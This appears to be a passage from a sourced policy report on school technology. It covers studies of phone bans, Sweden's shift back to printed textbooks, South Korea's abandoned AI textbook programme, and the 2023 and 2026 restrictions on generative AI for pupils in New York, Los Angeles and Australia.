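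The pouch study is much larger. Allcott and colleagues compared 1,777 schools that adopted pouches between 2023 and 2025 with tens of thousands that did not, weighted to resemble the adopters. They published their analysis plan in advance. The average effect on test scores was −0.002 SD, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average gain larger than about 0.008 SD, roughly an eighth of the English result. High schools gained 0.024 SD in maths, while middle schools' scores fell by about half as much. Pupils did not report paying more attention in class, although attention had already been following a different trend in the schools that later adopted pouches.

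About 62% of the adopting schools that the researchers could check had already told pupils to keep phones out of sight, and only 23% had had no formal policy. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of moving from keeping phones in bags to locking them away, rather than the effect of phone rules in general. English ministers plan a similar change for 2027. Removing phones doesn't guarantee attention. Allcott and colleagues suggest that pupils may have talked or used laptops instead, and that enforcing the rule may have taken up teaching time.

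Studies elsewhere are just as mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite a district-wide ban in Rio de Janeiro that raised test scores. In Chile, Shi and Villarroel's *The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms* found that restrictions modestly reduced recreational phone use but did not measurably improve scores. The only large randomised trial among these studies, by Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025), tested compulsory phone collection in class with nearly 17,000 students in Indian higher education. Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025).

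Distraction is the best supported of the three fears. Many pupils use phones in lessons, strict rules reduce that use, and the one trial that could rule out other explanations found a benefit. But the measured gains in schools range from zero to less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so these studies don't show that phones caused a large fall in attainment.

### Bullying and disorder

The best evidence that bans reduce bullying comes from Norway. Abrahamsson used an annual national survey in which pupils report how often others at their school tease, exclude or hit them. Two to four years after a ban, bullying had fallen by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations of school averages, which vary much less than individual pupils do. By the conversion that Allcott and colleagues use for survey answers, this is a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations for a pupil. The estimates for all pupils are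 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the fall for girls after three years is significant.

Abrahamsson also cites a Spanish study of two regions that banned phones, and bullying there fell by 15–18% among 12- to 14-year-olds. In the United States, phone pouches did not change how likely pupils thought they were to be bullied online by a schoolmate. These findings need not conflict, since a school ban doesn't stop pupils from sending cruel messages in the evening.

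Phone bans increased suspensions at first. In Florida, suspensions rose by 12% in the first year relative to schools with low phone use, and in-school suspensions rose by about 20%. In-school suspensions rose by about 30% among Black pupils but did not rise significantly among white or Hispanic pupils. In the study of phone pouches, suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, but the increase then faded.

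The timing in Florida suggests that most of the rise in suspensions came from punishing phone use, not from worse behaviour. The ban began with the school year, but the district did not discipline pupils for breaking it until a month later. Suspensions more than doubled in the month after that. An authority could probably avoid some of this rise by choosing milder penalties, such as confiscating a phone until the end of the day, which punishes the pupil without making them miss lessons.

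Enforcing a ban also takes staff time, but so does managing phones under looser rules. The University of Birmingham's *Managing phone use takes average UK school more than 100 hours* reports on 20 schools, 13 with restrictive policies and seven with permissive ones. An average-sized school could be spending more than 100 hours a week managing phones, and restrictive policies might save schools a little money.

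### Mental health

In a poll commissioned by Allcott and colleagues, American parents expected lockable phone pouches to improve mental health more than test scores or friendships. Pupils were less hopeful but also ranked mental health first. Yet studies of bans offer less support for fears about mental health than for other fears about phones.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared English secondary schools at a single point in time. The study's published plan, *Smartphones, social Media and Adolescent mental well-being*, called for 30 schools, some that allowed phones at breaks and lunchtimes and some that did not. According to the University of Birmingham's summary, the study found no difference in wellbeing, anxiety, depression, sleep, disruptive behaviour, or attainment in English and maths.

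This comparison cannot rule out a benefit. Schools with worse problems may have been more likely to restrict phones, as in the example of the two neighbouring schools. With only about 30 schools, the study could also have missed a small effect. It examined whether pupils do better without phones at break, not whether phones belong in lessons.

Norway again gives the most favourable result. Girls who spent three or more years under a ban made 2 to 2.7 fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms, against a pre-ban average of 3.4. They also saw their family doctors less often for these symptoms. But the share of girls who received any treatment did not fall, and there was no effect on boys or on pupils as a whole.

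A drop of more than half is surprisingly large for a rule that covers only the school day, especially since over half of the Norwegian schools with a ban had a lenient one. If phones at school were making girls ill, strict bans should have helped more than lenient ones, but Abrahamsson could not clearly distinguish their effects. Her finding is a good reason to repeat the study, but it does not justify a policy on its own.

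American pupils' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) in the year their schools adopted phone pouches. Two years later, it was 0.16 SD higher than in comparable schools. Zaske (2026), in *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, a Stanford report on the research, suggested that schools might see gains if they persisted. But the early fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches late, while the later rise came from the first adopters, so no one has yet observed both changes in the same large group of schools. Few schools supplied wellbeing data, and the researchers had only about 3,400 yearly school results for wellbeing, compared with more than 214,000 for test scores.

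Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, found no evidence that American state bans had improved young people's mental health. He called this finding preliminary because he had little data from after the bans. The Indian trial found no significant change in overall wellbeing either.

### Which pupils gain most

| Study | Average effect on grades or test scores | Group with the clearest gain |
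|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy, England | +0.064 SD | Lowest-scoring fifth at age 11: +0.14 SD |
| Kessel and colleagues, Sweden | None | Not tested |
| Abrahamsson, Norway | None on overall grades | Girls under a ban throughout middle school: +0.08 SD |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | +0.6 percentiles in the second year | Boys: +1.4 percentiles on the second spring tests |
| Allcott and colleagues, United States | −0.002 SD | High school maths: +0.024 SD |
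| Goodyear and colleagues, England | No difference in English or maths | None reported |

The evidence that phone bans help is strongest for low attainers. In England, the fifth of pupils with the lowest scores at age 11 gained 0.14 SD, the next fifth gained 0.10 SD, and the top fifth did not change significantly. Beland and Murphy inferred that strong pupils can concentrate with or without phones in the room. Weaker students also gained more than average in the Indian trial. In Norway, girls' overall grades rose more if their fathers had a vocational education or less. However, the pouch study found no reliable difference in effect between richer and poorer schools, or between better-off and disadvantaged pupils.

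Older pupils also seem to gain more. The English effect was smaller at age 14 and not statistically significant, Florida's elementary schools saw no significant gain in scores, and American high schools did better than middle schools. This makes sense because older pupils use their phones more, so a ban removes more distraction.

Only girls gained in Norway, and only boys gained in Florida. Abrahamsson thought girls might benefit more because they spend more time on their phones, but her tests could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference in grades. An authority should not design a phone rule around either result.

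### Harm done by phones at home

The disappointing results don't refute the view that phones damage children's mental health, because a study of school bans could find no effect even if phones were doing great harm. Norwegian teenagers use their phones most between 7 and 9 p.m., then between 4 and 7 p.m. If the damage comes from late nights, social comparison and messages at home, a rule that ends with the last lesson leaves most of it untouched.

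The argument is sound, but it also weakens the case for school bans as a mental health measure, unless a ban at school changes habits at home. A ban might make pupils less dependent on their phones, or they might make up the lost phone time in the evening. Saffer found no sign that pupils were making up the time, and the Birmingham team concluded that school bans were "not enough" to tackle the harms of phones and social media.

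Experiments that reduce use at home would give better evidence on harm there. Allcott and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which deactivating Facebook for four weeks raised wellbeing by 0.09 SD, but most of the similar research they review involved adults or college students. In the commentary *Smartphone use and mental health*, public health researchers Weiss and Bonell (2025) judged the evidence that social media causes poor mental health in adolescents to be weak. Most studies only show that the two occur together, and unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. The United Kingdom's planned restrictions on social media for under-16s should provide a more direct test. According to the University of Birmingham's *SMART Schools* page, the same research programme will collect data on these restrictions from December 2026 to summer 2028.

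## Classroom screens in Sweden and AI textbooks in South Korea: two promotions withdrawn

While some education authorities were trying to keep phones out of lessons, others were putting screens into classrooms. Sweden told its preschools to give every child access to digital tools, and South Korea planned to make AI-powered textbooks compulsory. Both governments later retreated from these policies, so officials can be wrong to promote a technology as well as to ban it.

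### Sweden's return to printed books

By 2015, about 80% of pupils at Sweden's state-funded high schools had individual access to a digital device, according to *Open*'s *Why Is Sweden Ditching Screens for Books, and What Happens Next?* The government adopted a national digital strategy for schools in 2017, and *Open* reports that tablets became compulsory in preschools in 2019. The rule seems to have been looser, since the Government of Sweden's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024) describes a duty for preschool teachers to ensure every child has access to digital tools, which a preschool could presumably meet with a few shared tablets.

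Sweden's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2022, wanted children to read more and use screens less. The government dropped a new digital strategy proposed by the National Agency for Education after neuroscientists and paediatricians criticised it in a consultation. The Daily Star's *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact* calls their work a government-commissioned review, which sounds more systematic than a consultation, where experts give their opinion of a proposal and don't normally search for and weigh every relevant study.

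The Swedish government used funding, legislation, inspections and national tests to support printed books. It allocated 685 million kronor for textbooks and teachers' guides in 2023 and 658 million in 2024, and proposed 755 million for 2025. The three-year total is about 2.1 billion kronor, or very roughly $75 million a year. The government aimed to provide one textbook per pupil in each subject. Since July 2024 the Education Act has guaranteed pupils access to textbooks, and the government told the schools inspectorate to check whether pupils had them. It also kept the national tests in the third year of school on paper.

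The preschool requirement took longer to remove. The agency proposed the change in June 2024, and TBS Graduates' *Sweden goes back to physicals books and paper based classwork at schools* reports that preschools have not had to use digital tools since 2025. *Back to books* (Savage, 2026) describes criticism from technology companies, educators and computer scientists that the new policy could hurt pupils' job prospects and even the Swedish economy.

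Three years of spending on textbooks had put more books in schools, but older pupils still had laptops, which municipalities pay for and pupils can take home. On 9 September 2026 the education minister, Simona Mohamsson, announced that schools would withdraw these laptops and tablets, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Szwecja* (2026). She also proposed at least 60 minutes of reading every school day. These were plans for cross-party talks and had not yet become rules. A curriculum with more emphasis on books is not due to be fully in place until 2028 (Politis' *Sweden limits screens in schools as government returns to books*).

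### What reading scores and screen studies can show

Mohamsson blamed screens for Swedish 15-year-olds' results in PISA 2025, which had come out the day before. One in three had fallen short of the basic level in reading, up from 18% in 2018.

The preschool rule cannot explain this decline, because the pupils who sat PISA in 2025 were already about nine or ten when the rule began in 2019. Laptops later in school could have contributed, but so could phones at home, the pandemic or changes in who was taking the test. A national average has no comparison group, so it cannot separate these causes. It would also be unfair to blame the fall in reading between 2018 and 2025 on the government's promotion of books, which covered only two of those years and came after most of these pupils' schooling.

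If municipalities bought laptops in different years, researchers may be able to get better evidence by comparing pupils' progress before and after the purchases, as economists have done with phone bans.

Experiments have tested the narrower question of whether people understand the same text better on paper than on a screen. *Paper vs. screen*, a study of visual processing, cites a meta-analysis of more than 170,000 people, from six-year-olds to adults, in which readers understood more on paper. The advantage appeared for informative texts but not for stories, and it was larger when readers had a time limit. *Relation between digital tool practices in the language arts classroom* describes the average effect across several meta-analyses as small, and suggests that pupils may read less carefully on devices because they associate them with leisure.

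Individual studies disagree. *Digital versus Paper Reading*, a systematic review, found some experiments with no difference and others that favoured paper by 0.15 to 0.44 SD. An advantage of 0.44 SD would move an average pupil up to about the 67th percentile. In the experiment *An investigation of the effects of different text formats*, 11- and 12-year-olds who read schoolbook texts on screens understood them about as well as those who read them in print.

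These findings give Sweden a reasonable case for buying printed textbooks, which are mostly informative texts, and a weaker one for preferring printed stories to digital ones. The large meta-analysis included no children under six, so it provides no direct evidence about preschools, where the government most wanted to remove screens. An experiment on one text in one sitting also cannot show whether using a school laptop for years makes a child a worse reader.

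The government's published case for changing course cites research on screens in general and a correlation between falling PISA scores and phone use. It includes no measurement of the effects of digital tools in Swedish preschools and gives no sign that Sweden had piloted the requirement. The best-documented warning, from the neuroscientists and paediatricians, came only when the agency was consulting on its next strategy.

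### South Korea's plan for AI textbooks

South Korea's education ministry set out a more ambitious plan, for AI textbooks, in June 2023. Software would analyse each pupil's level and pace and adjust the lessons, and teachers would use the data to guide their classes. The textbooks would start in 2025 with mathematics, English, information technology and special-education Korean, and cover most other subjects by 2028 (Hong (2026), in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*).

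State auditors later examined how the ministry had reached this decision. According to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, officials settled it in seven internal meetings. They also held 22 roundtables, forums and workshops, but never asked pupils, parents and teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry ran no pilot. It invited publishers to submit textbooks for approval in August 2023 but did not supply the technical specifications until December, so publishers had to redesign their systems.

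Before the launch, teachers, schools and civic groups raised concerns about training, devices, privacy and cost. In 2024 the National Assembly's research service estimated that subscriptions could cost between 1.93 trillion and 6.62 trillion won over four years. That October, regional education superintendents wrote to the ministry asking it to slow down (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal After 2026"*).

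In November the ministry dropped Korean and home economics, which were planned for later, and delayed social studies and science by a year, but it kept the 2025 launch. It had budgeted $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). In January 2025, with opposition growing in the National Assembly and less than two months before the start of term, it let each school decide whether to use the AI textbooks that year.

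### How many schools and pupils used them

Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education* reports that by mid-February, 3,849 of 11,921 schools had chosen the textbooks or planned to. The auditors then checked how much pupils at these schools used the textbooks in the first three months of term, and in July they surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers there.

| Measure, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
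| Schools that chose the textbooks or planned to, February | 32.3% |
| Pupils in adopting schools who used them on more than ten days, March to May | 8.1% |
| Pupils in adopting schools who never logged in, March to May | 60% |
| Surveyed teachers still using them, July | 14.5% |

The most common reason teachers gave for not using the textbooks, cited by 53%, was that they were little more than digital copies of the printed ones. One pupil told reporters that the lessons were not suited to her level and that she found it hard to concentrate on a laptop (Scroll.in). Others complained of factual errors, technical faults and extra work.

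In the south-eastern city of Daegu, 98.9% of schools adopted the textbooks. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, Baek Seung-ah of the Democratic Party, which had moved from opposition into government, argued that so many schools could not have signed up without pressure. She cited ministry figures showing that only 14.2% of the city's third-year primary pupils, 12.2% of first-year middle school pupils and 7% of first-year high school pupils had logged in (진 (2025), in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’*). Daegu had given 75% of its vote to the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government created the programme. In more liberal Sejong, 8% of schools took part (Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*). Adoption therefore seems to reflect local politics more than teachers' interest.

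These figures cover a new product's first term and measure use, so they do not show whether pupils who used the textbooks regularly learned more or less mathematics. Publishers pointed to their own survey, in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful (Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025)). That is compatible with the auditors' findings, because teachers who disliked the software had mostly stopped using it and were not among the active users.

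### The 2025 law and its aftermath

Opposition politicians had tried to end the programme before it began by passing a bill that reduced the textbooks to "educational material", but Yoon's government vetoed it (Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks to Be Downgraded Again to "Educational Material" Status... Publishers Outraged*). Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office after impeachment, and the opposition won the presidential election that followed. On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly passed a new version of the bill, which limited the legal meaning of "textbook" to printed books and e-books (Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025)).

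The main change for schools was the loss of government support for textbook subscriptions, since they could already refuse the textbooks. Take-up fell from 37% in the first term to 19% in September, leaving 2,095 schools, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Abandons AI Textbooks After Four-Month Trial*. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* had reported forecasts that only 2–3% of schools would apply for the next term. Daegu added 5.1 billion won to its budget while other regions cut theirs.

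The auditors put public spending on preparations between 2023 and 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, or roughly $900 million. Publishers, who have an interest in a high figure, say they invested another 800 billion won. In June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in damages, having already filed a constitutional complaint.

On 23 July a Seoul court dismissed an earlier suit by two publishers against the January 2025 decision to make adoption optional, and the publishers said they might appeal (이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026)). Three weeks later the same court also dismissed a case over subscription fees brought by one of the two, Chunjae Textbook (박 (2026), in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*).

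Several companies have cut staff, and one, Woongjin Thinkbig, has left the AI textbook business. Visang Education spent 37% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, although its sales and profits rose (박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*). Publishers that lost money by following one government's plan may be slow to invest in a later one, even if it is better.

### Why promotions are harder to undo than bans

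New York City ended its first phone ban in 2015 by rewriting a regulation, and it had no suppliers to compensate. When a government promotes a technology, it persuades other people to spend money on it, and in South Korea those people want some of their money back. Sweden's retreat has been easier, probably because schools can use laptops for many things, while software written for the Korean curriculum has few other buyers. But Sweden is paying for books to replace the screens, and its municipalities had already spent money on the devices.

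South Korea's ministry dropped the requirement to use AI textbooks before the first lesson, so the country's experience does not prove that compulsory use would have failed. The closest test is Daegu, where almost every school signed up but pupils mostly did not use the software, much as English primary teachers had ignored the calculator requirement in the first national curriculum. A legal duty can get a product into a school, but teachers who think it is no better than the printed book will keep using the book.

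A trial in a few dozen schools would probably have revealed that complaint in 2024, before most of the money had gone. The auditors have since told the ministry to run pilots before introducing any new type of textbook. Politicians would also have to wait for the results. South Korea's National Assembly first voted to downgrade the AI textbooks before any class had used them, and its final vote came four months before the auditors published their figures on use.

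## Blocking ChatGPT in New York City, Los Angeles and Australia

Sweden and South Korea promoted classroom technology and later withdrew it. New York City, Los Angeles and most of Australia instead blocked ChatGPT on public school networks and devices soon after its release in November 2022, then lifted the restrictions within about a year. In 2026 the two American cities barred pupils from generative AI again, while Australian ministers kept their AI advice but began to cut back on screens.

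### New York City's first block and the wait for guidance

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York did the same in early January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) lists Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland among the districts that followed. Chancellor Banks ended New York's block on 18 May 2023 and attributed the original decision partly to "knee-jerk fear".

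New York City took much longer to decide what should replace the ban. On 4 October 2023 it announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach, which *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) contrasted with the ban less than a year before. The city released preliminary guidance for schools on 24 March 2026, 34 months after the ban ended.

Meanwhile, some schools wrote rules on acceptable use, some banned AI, and others never formally discussed it. By spring 2025, staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding several meetings a week with students they suspected of misusing AI, according to Route Fifty's *NYC's Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026). The assistant principal, Joe Vincente, had no city guidance to work from.

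The March guidance sorted uses of AI into the colours of a traffic light. It forbade red uses, and Digital Government Hub's *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists automated decisions about discipline, promotion, graduation and special education among them. Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reported that the guidance encouraged teachers to "explore" AI for planning lessons and drafting messages, but not for grading. Almost everything a pupil might do with AI fell under yellow, which left the decision to the teacher. The guidance therefore added little on pupils' work, because teachers had already been making that decision on their own for nearly three years.

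In a statement released by New York City Public Schools (2026), Thomas Sheppard, a parent leader in the city's data privacy working group, called the draft guidance an important milestone. Other parents were angry and demanded a moratorium at a long meeting of the city's education panel that spring. In June the department delayed the guidance. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and in July he also asked for a pause on software purchases.

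### New York's policy of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, eight days before classes began, Mayor Mamdani and Samuels announced rules much tighter than the March draft. The rules vary by age, as Klein (2026) described in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* and Gould (2026) in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*.

| Grades | Generative AI for pupils | School laptops and tablets |
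|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 2 | Banned for the 2026–27 school year | No individual devices for most pupils |
| 3 to 5 | Banned for the 2026–27 school year | At most 30 minutes a day, recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Banned for the 2026–27 school year | At most 45 minutes a day, recommended |
| High school | Five pilot programmes with approved tools | No daily limit |

The ban covers chatbots, AI tutors and other tools that respond to a pupil's prompts. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English may still use technology they need to follow lessons, and the device limits have exceptions for computer-based tests, e-books, coding and robotics. The city also bans pupils of every age from using "companion chatbots", which offer emotional or mental health support.

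A high school can run the pilots in at most five classes, with a cap on minutes or assignments. The tools include Quill for language arts and Edia for mathematics.

The city is switching off the generative AI features of about 38 other products on school devices, and it will drop any product that doesn't work without them. An official cited the reading program Amira Learning and products from the publisher HMH as examples. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that officials had not released the full list, and that it was unclear how they would enforce the rules or decide how much AI was acceptable. In 2023 the city had only to block a website, but by 2026 companies had built chatbots into software that schools were already paying for.

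The rules for teachers did not change. They may not use AI to decide a grade, but they may use it with caution to plan lessons, write to parents and analyse pupils' data, including the results of ten-year-olds, who may not use AI in class themselves.

#### Objections from both sides

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the technology and equity nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that the policy looked like a "knee-jerk reaction". Banks had used nearly the same phrase to disown the first block. Brizard argued that children in richer families would learn to use AI at home, while poorer children would fall behind.

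A school rule doesn't apply to laptops at home, so richer children will probably get more practice. But Brizard's conclusion also requires that children who start using AI at 11 end up better at it than those who start at 14. Chatbots have changed so much since 2022 that skills learned on one may be of little use three years later. The argument is stronger for pupils who leave high school without having used AI with a teacher's help, and the pilots will reach only some of them.

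Campaigners for stricter rules had the opposite complaint. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that urges caution about AI, said the city had given children above second grade screen-time recommendations that schools could easily ignore. She also objected to testing AI on high school pupils before the city had written safeguards. The AI Moratorium Coalition, an alliance of teachers, parents and pupils, called the policy a step in the right direction, but disliked the pilots and the loose limits on staff, and wanted measures for judging AI tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that high schools should be covered too, because teenagers were vulnerable to using chatbots as free therapy.

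Clancy is right about screen time, where the policy's numbers are only advice. Her claim that the policy does not significantly change children's lives at school is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much AI children were using there. Chalkbeat reported that city officials admitted they had little hard data on this.

The same gap makes the policy hard to judge. The city has promised to assess its impact during the year, but if pupils are using little AI in spring 2027, that could be because the ban worked or because they never used much. Three months into the school year, there appear to be no published results.

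### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, changed its mind even more quickly. In August 2023, eight months after the block, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said that the district was considering a more permissive policy. On 20 March 2024, 15 months after the block, it launched its own AI chatbot platform, Ed, which was meant to adapt to each pupil's needs. The platform later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

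In summer 2026 the Los Angeles school board set maximum screen times for each grade, took devices away from kindergarten and first-grade pupils, and stopped pupils from choosing their own YouTube videos. The district had no specific rules on AI, but a committee was to consider them. On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) explained to parents how they could help with the decision.

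The next day officials told the committee that they had already made it. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software was now blocking all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and the school board. Campaigners from Schools Beyond Screens had to rewrite their speeches on the spot. One began by asking the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it.

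The Los Angeles moratorium applies to an estimated 378,000 pupils across all grades. It lasts for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its AI policies, according to Merod (2026), in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*. It is stricter than New York's policy in that it includes high schools and has no pilots. But it blocks AI tools only on district-owned devices, so teenagers can still use chatbots on their own devices.

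Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained that New York had promised parents a voice and then "got a policy handed to them after the fact". Her complaint fits Los Angeles at least as well. Parents there were pleased with the result, so few objected to how the district had reached it. If the committee now recommends letting older pupils use AI, more parents may object.

### State laws on classroom technology

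In 2026 several legislatures began to write limits on classroom technology into state laws, which are harder to drop than city rules. More than a dozen states considered such bills. Seven, some run by Republicans and some by Democrats, enacted laws on school-issued devices and digital tools, according to EdWeek Market Brief figures cited by Klein (2026).

Utah's law bans schools from using AI to grade pupils' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning. It also substantially limits screen time, particularly in the early elementary grades. New York City's advisory guidance for teachers has much the same rule on grading, so a heavily Republican legislature and a city led by a democratic socialist mayor reached similar conclusions. Researchers could compare how often teachers in the two places let AI mark essays, though the places differ in many other ways.

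The federal government has given schools conflicting signals. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order promoting AI throughout school education, including training for teachers. In May 2026 the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time to protect pupils' concentration and health. An assistant education secretary has since urged schools to consider whether a tool has educational value, not only how long pupils use it.

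### Australia's framework for generative AI

In 2023 every Australian state and territory except South Australia restricted ChatGPT in its public schools. In February that year, education ministers agreed to develop a national framework as a common alternative. They assigned it to a taskforce of officials from the states, the non-government schools and national education bodies. The taskforce consulted unions, teachers, students and industry. Ministers approved the framework in October and released it on 1 December 2023, and the states and territories then dropped their restrictions. Schools began using the framework in the first term of 2024.

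The Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools has six principles and 25 guiding statements (Furze, 2023, *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*). The principles are teaching and learning; human and social wellbeing; transparency; fairness; accountability; and privacy, security and safety. The privacy wording is among the firmest. Schools should use only tools that avoid collecting unnecessary data and "prohibit the sale of student data", a phrase the Australian Department of Education highlighted at the launch.

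ENETOSH, a European network for safety education, calls the framework "aspirational in nature". It describes what good use should look like and carries no penalty. State and territory governments still decide which programs their public schools use, and non-government school authorities decide for theirs. The framework does not cover software that makes predictions about pupils.

#### Reviews and funding

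Ministers promised to review the framework every year, and in June 2025 they endorsed a very favourable 2024 review. According to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, the framework had correctly identified existing problems and predicted new ones, such as the increased use of AI deepfakes.

The taskforce that wrote the framework also reviewed it, and the published review has no figures on how many schools follow the framework or what pupils do differently. The framework may have predicted a risk correctly without affecting any lessons. In August 2026 its official page, the Australian Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, still cited the 2024 review, although a 2025 review was supposed to follow.

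A parliamentary committee's *List of recommendations* (Australian Parliament) includes a faster implementation plan for the framework and money for hubs where schools could get technical advice. In its response, tabled in April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) supported only one of the 25 recommendations, on general school funding. It "noted" the other 24, which commits it to nothing.

Ministers funded work on the framework by giving A$1.8 million to Education Services Australia, a body that the country's education ministers own, to set expectations for AI products on privacy, human rights and educational value. Software companies can already assess themselves against the privacy module, while a standard on ethics and human rights is still being piloted. The work puts pressure on suppliers, as New York is trying to do with its 38 products, and adds no requirements for teachers.

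The federal government also put A$5 million into four pilots, one in Western Australia and three in New South Wales, under a fund for reducing teachers' workload. Such pilots can show whether a chatbot saves teachers time, but they will probably not reveal much about whether pupils learn more.

#### South Australia

South Australia never restricted ChatGPT, and its education department is trialling its own chatbot, EdChat. New South Wales did restrict ChatGPT, but is now trialling a chatbot similar to EdChat, NSWEduChat. Running a chatbot lets education officials set its safeguards and record how pupils use it, whereas from a block they mostly learn what pupils aren't doing on school equipment.

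South Australia, which was the state most relaxed about ChatGPT, is now among the strictest on screens. Education Ministers Meeting's *Communiqué* (2026), from July, records a A$75 million South Australian policy called "Kids off Screens". Cedar News' *Screen time to be restricted in SA public primary schools* (2026) reports that the state's public primary schools will ban laptops and tablets from 2027 for students from reception, the first year of school, to Year 2. The two positions are consistent, since a five-year-old with a tablet and a 16-year-old with a chatbot pose different problems. The ban suggests that South Australia's early decision on ChatGPT came from a judgement about the chatbot rather than a general enthusiasm for devices.

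Other ministers have moved in the same direction. At the July meeting they asked for advice on returning the national writing test to pen and paper, and agreed to discuss the use and impact of AI at their next meeting. After the PISA 2025 results came out in September, the federal education minister, Jason Clare, called for a "digital detox". The Educator's *PISA 2025 results show ‘digital detox’ needed, says Jason Clare* quotes him as saying that results decline as children spend more time online. That is only a correlation, like the one the Swedish government cited.

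But Australian pupils had also recorded their worst scores yet in a national test of digital literacy, according to The Australia Today's *Australian students record worst-ever digital literacy results despite growing AI use*. A minister could reasonably respond to those scores with more lessons on computers. Clare asked a national research organisation to investigate the causes, and insisted that pupils still needed to learn how to use AI and when not to.

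### Whether the blocks reduced use

None of these authorities appears to have published figures on how much its first block reduced pupils' use of ChatGPT. Pupils in New York could still use it on their own phones and at home. Home access mattered more, because one of the main worries was that chatbots would do pupils' homework. A block at school may have moved some use to the evening, when no teacher could see it.

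New York's 2026 ban should have more effect during the school day, because the city now also forbids pupils to use their phones at school. It does no more to limit the use of AI for homework. Ross (2026) argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that schools therefore need to teach pupils when to use AI, regardless of what they block. That seems right for eighth-graders, but it is less persuasive for six-year-olds, who do little homework and mostly depend on adults for access to AI.

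Australia had an unusually good chance to find out what blocking ChatGPT does. For most of 2023, South Australia allowed it in public schools while the other states restricted it, and private schools in every state could decide for themselves. A survey of pupils in Adelaide and Melbourne that winter would have cost little and given a rough answer, but nobody seems to have done one, and by 2024 the chance had gone. American researchers had missed a similar chance with calculators in the 1980s.

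New South Wales has since addressed AI use at home without a block. Under a rule announced on 1 September 2026, schools may set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's leaving qualification. The task can count for at most 15% of the school-based component, according to the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026). Pupils can still ask a chatbot to write the task, but they have much less to gain, and the rule doesn't depend on anyone detecting AI in the finished work.

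### Why the bans came back in 2026

The new bans were not based on any finding about the old ones. Officials' reasons had also changed. In January 2023, New York officials worried about learning, safety and accuracy. In September 2026, Mamdani spoke mainly about companies, saying that their purpose was "to produce a profit" and that they should not mine children's data. He had won the mayoralty on promises that included protecting consumers, and he put the burden of proof on the sellers. His argument did not depend on whether chatbots had harmed pupils' learning in the meantime.

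Parents and teachers had also organised. The AI Moratorium Coalition launched in autumn 2025, and within a year both cities had adopted much of what campaigners wanted. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem and a member of the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the speed of the movement had surprised him. New York's slowness helped the movement. Between May 2023 and March 2026 the city gave parents no official policy to support or oppose, and the draft it then produced left nearly everything to individual teachers.

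The campaign against AI also drew strength from the campaign against screens, which had already won phone bans and limits on laptops. In Norway, for example, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced a near-ban on generative AI for elementary pupils in June 2026, with limits for older ones. South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) links the near-ban to a broad decline in test scores and the 2024 smartphone ban. The decline came before the smartphone ban, so chatbots can have caused little of it. Governments were adding AI to the technologies they already suspected for other reasons.

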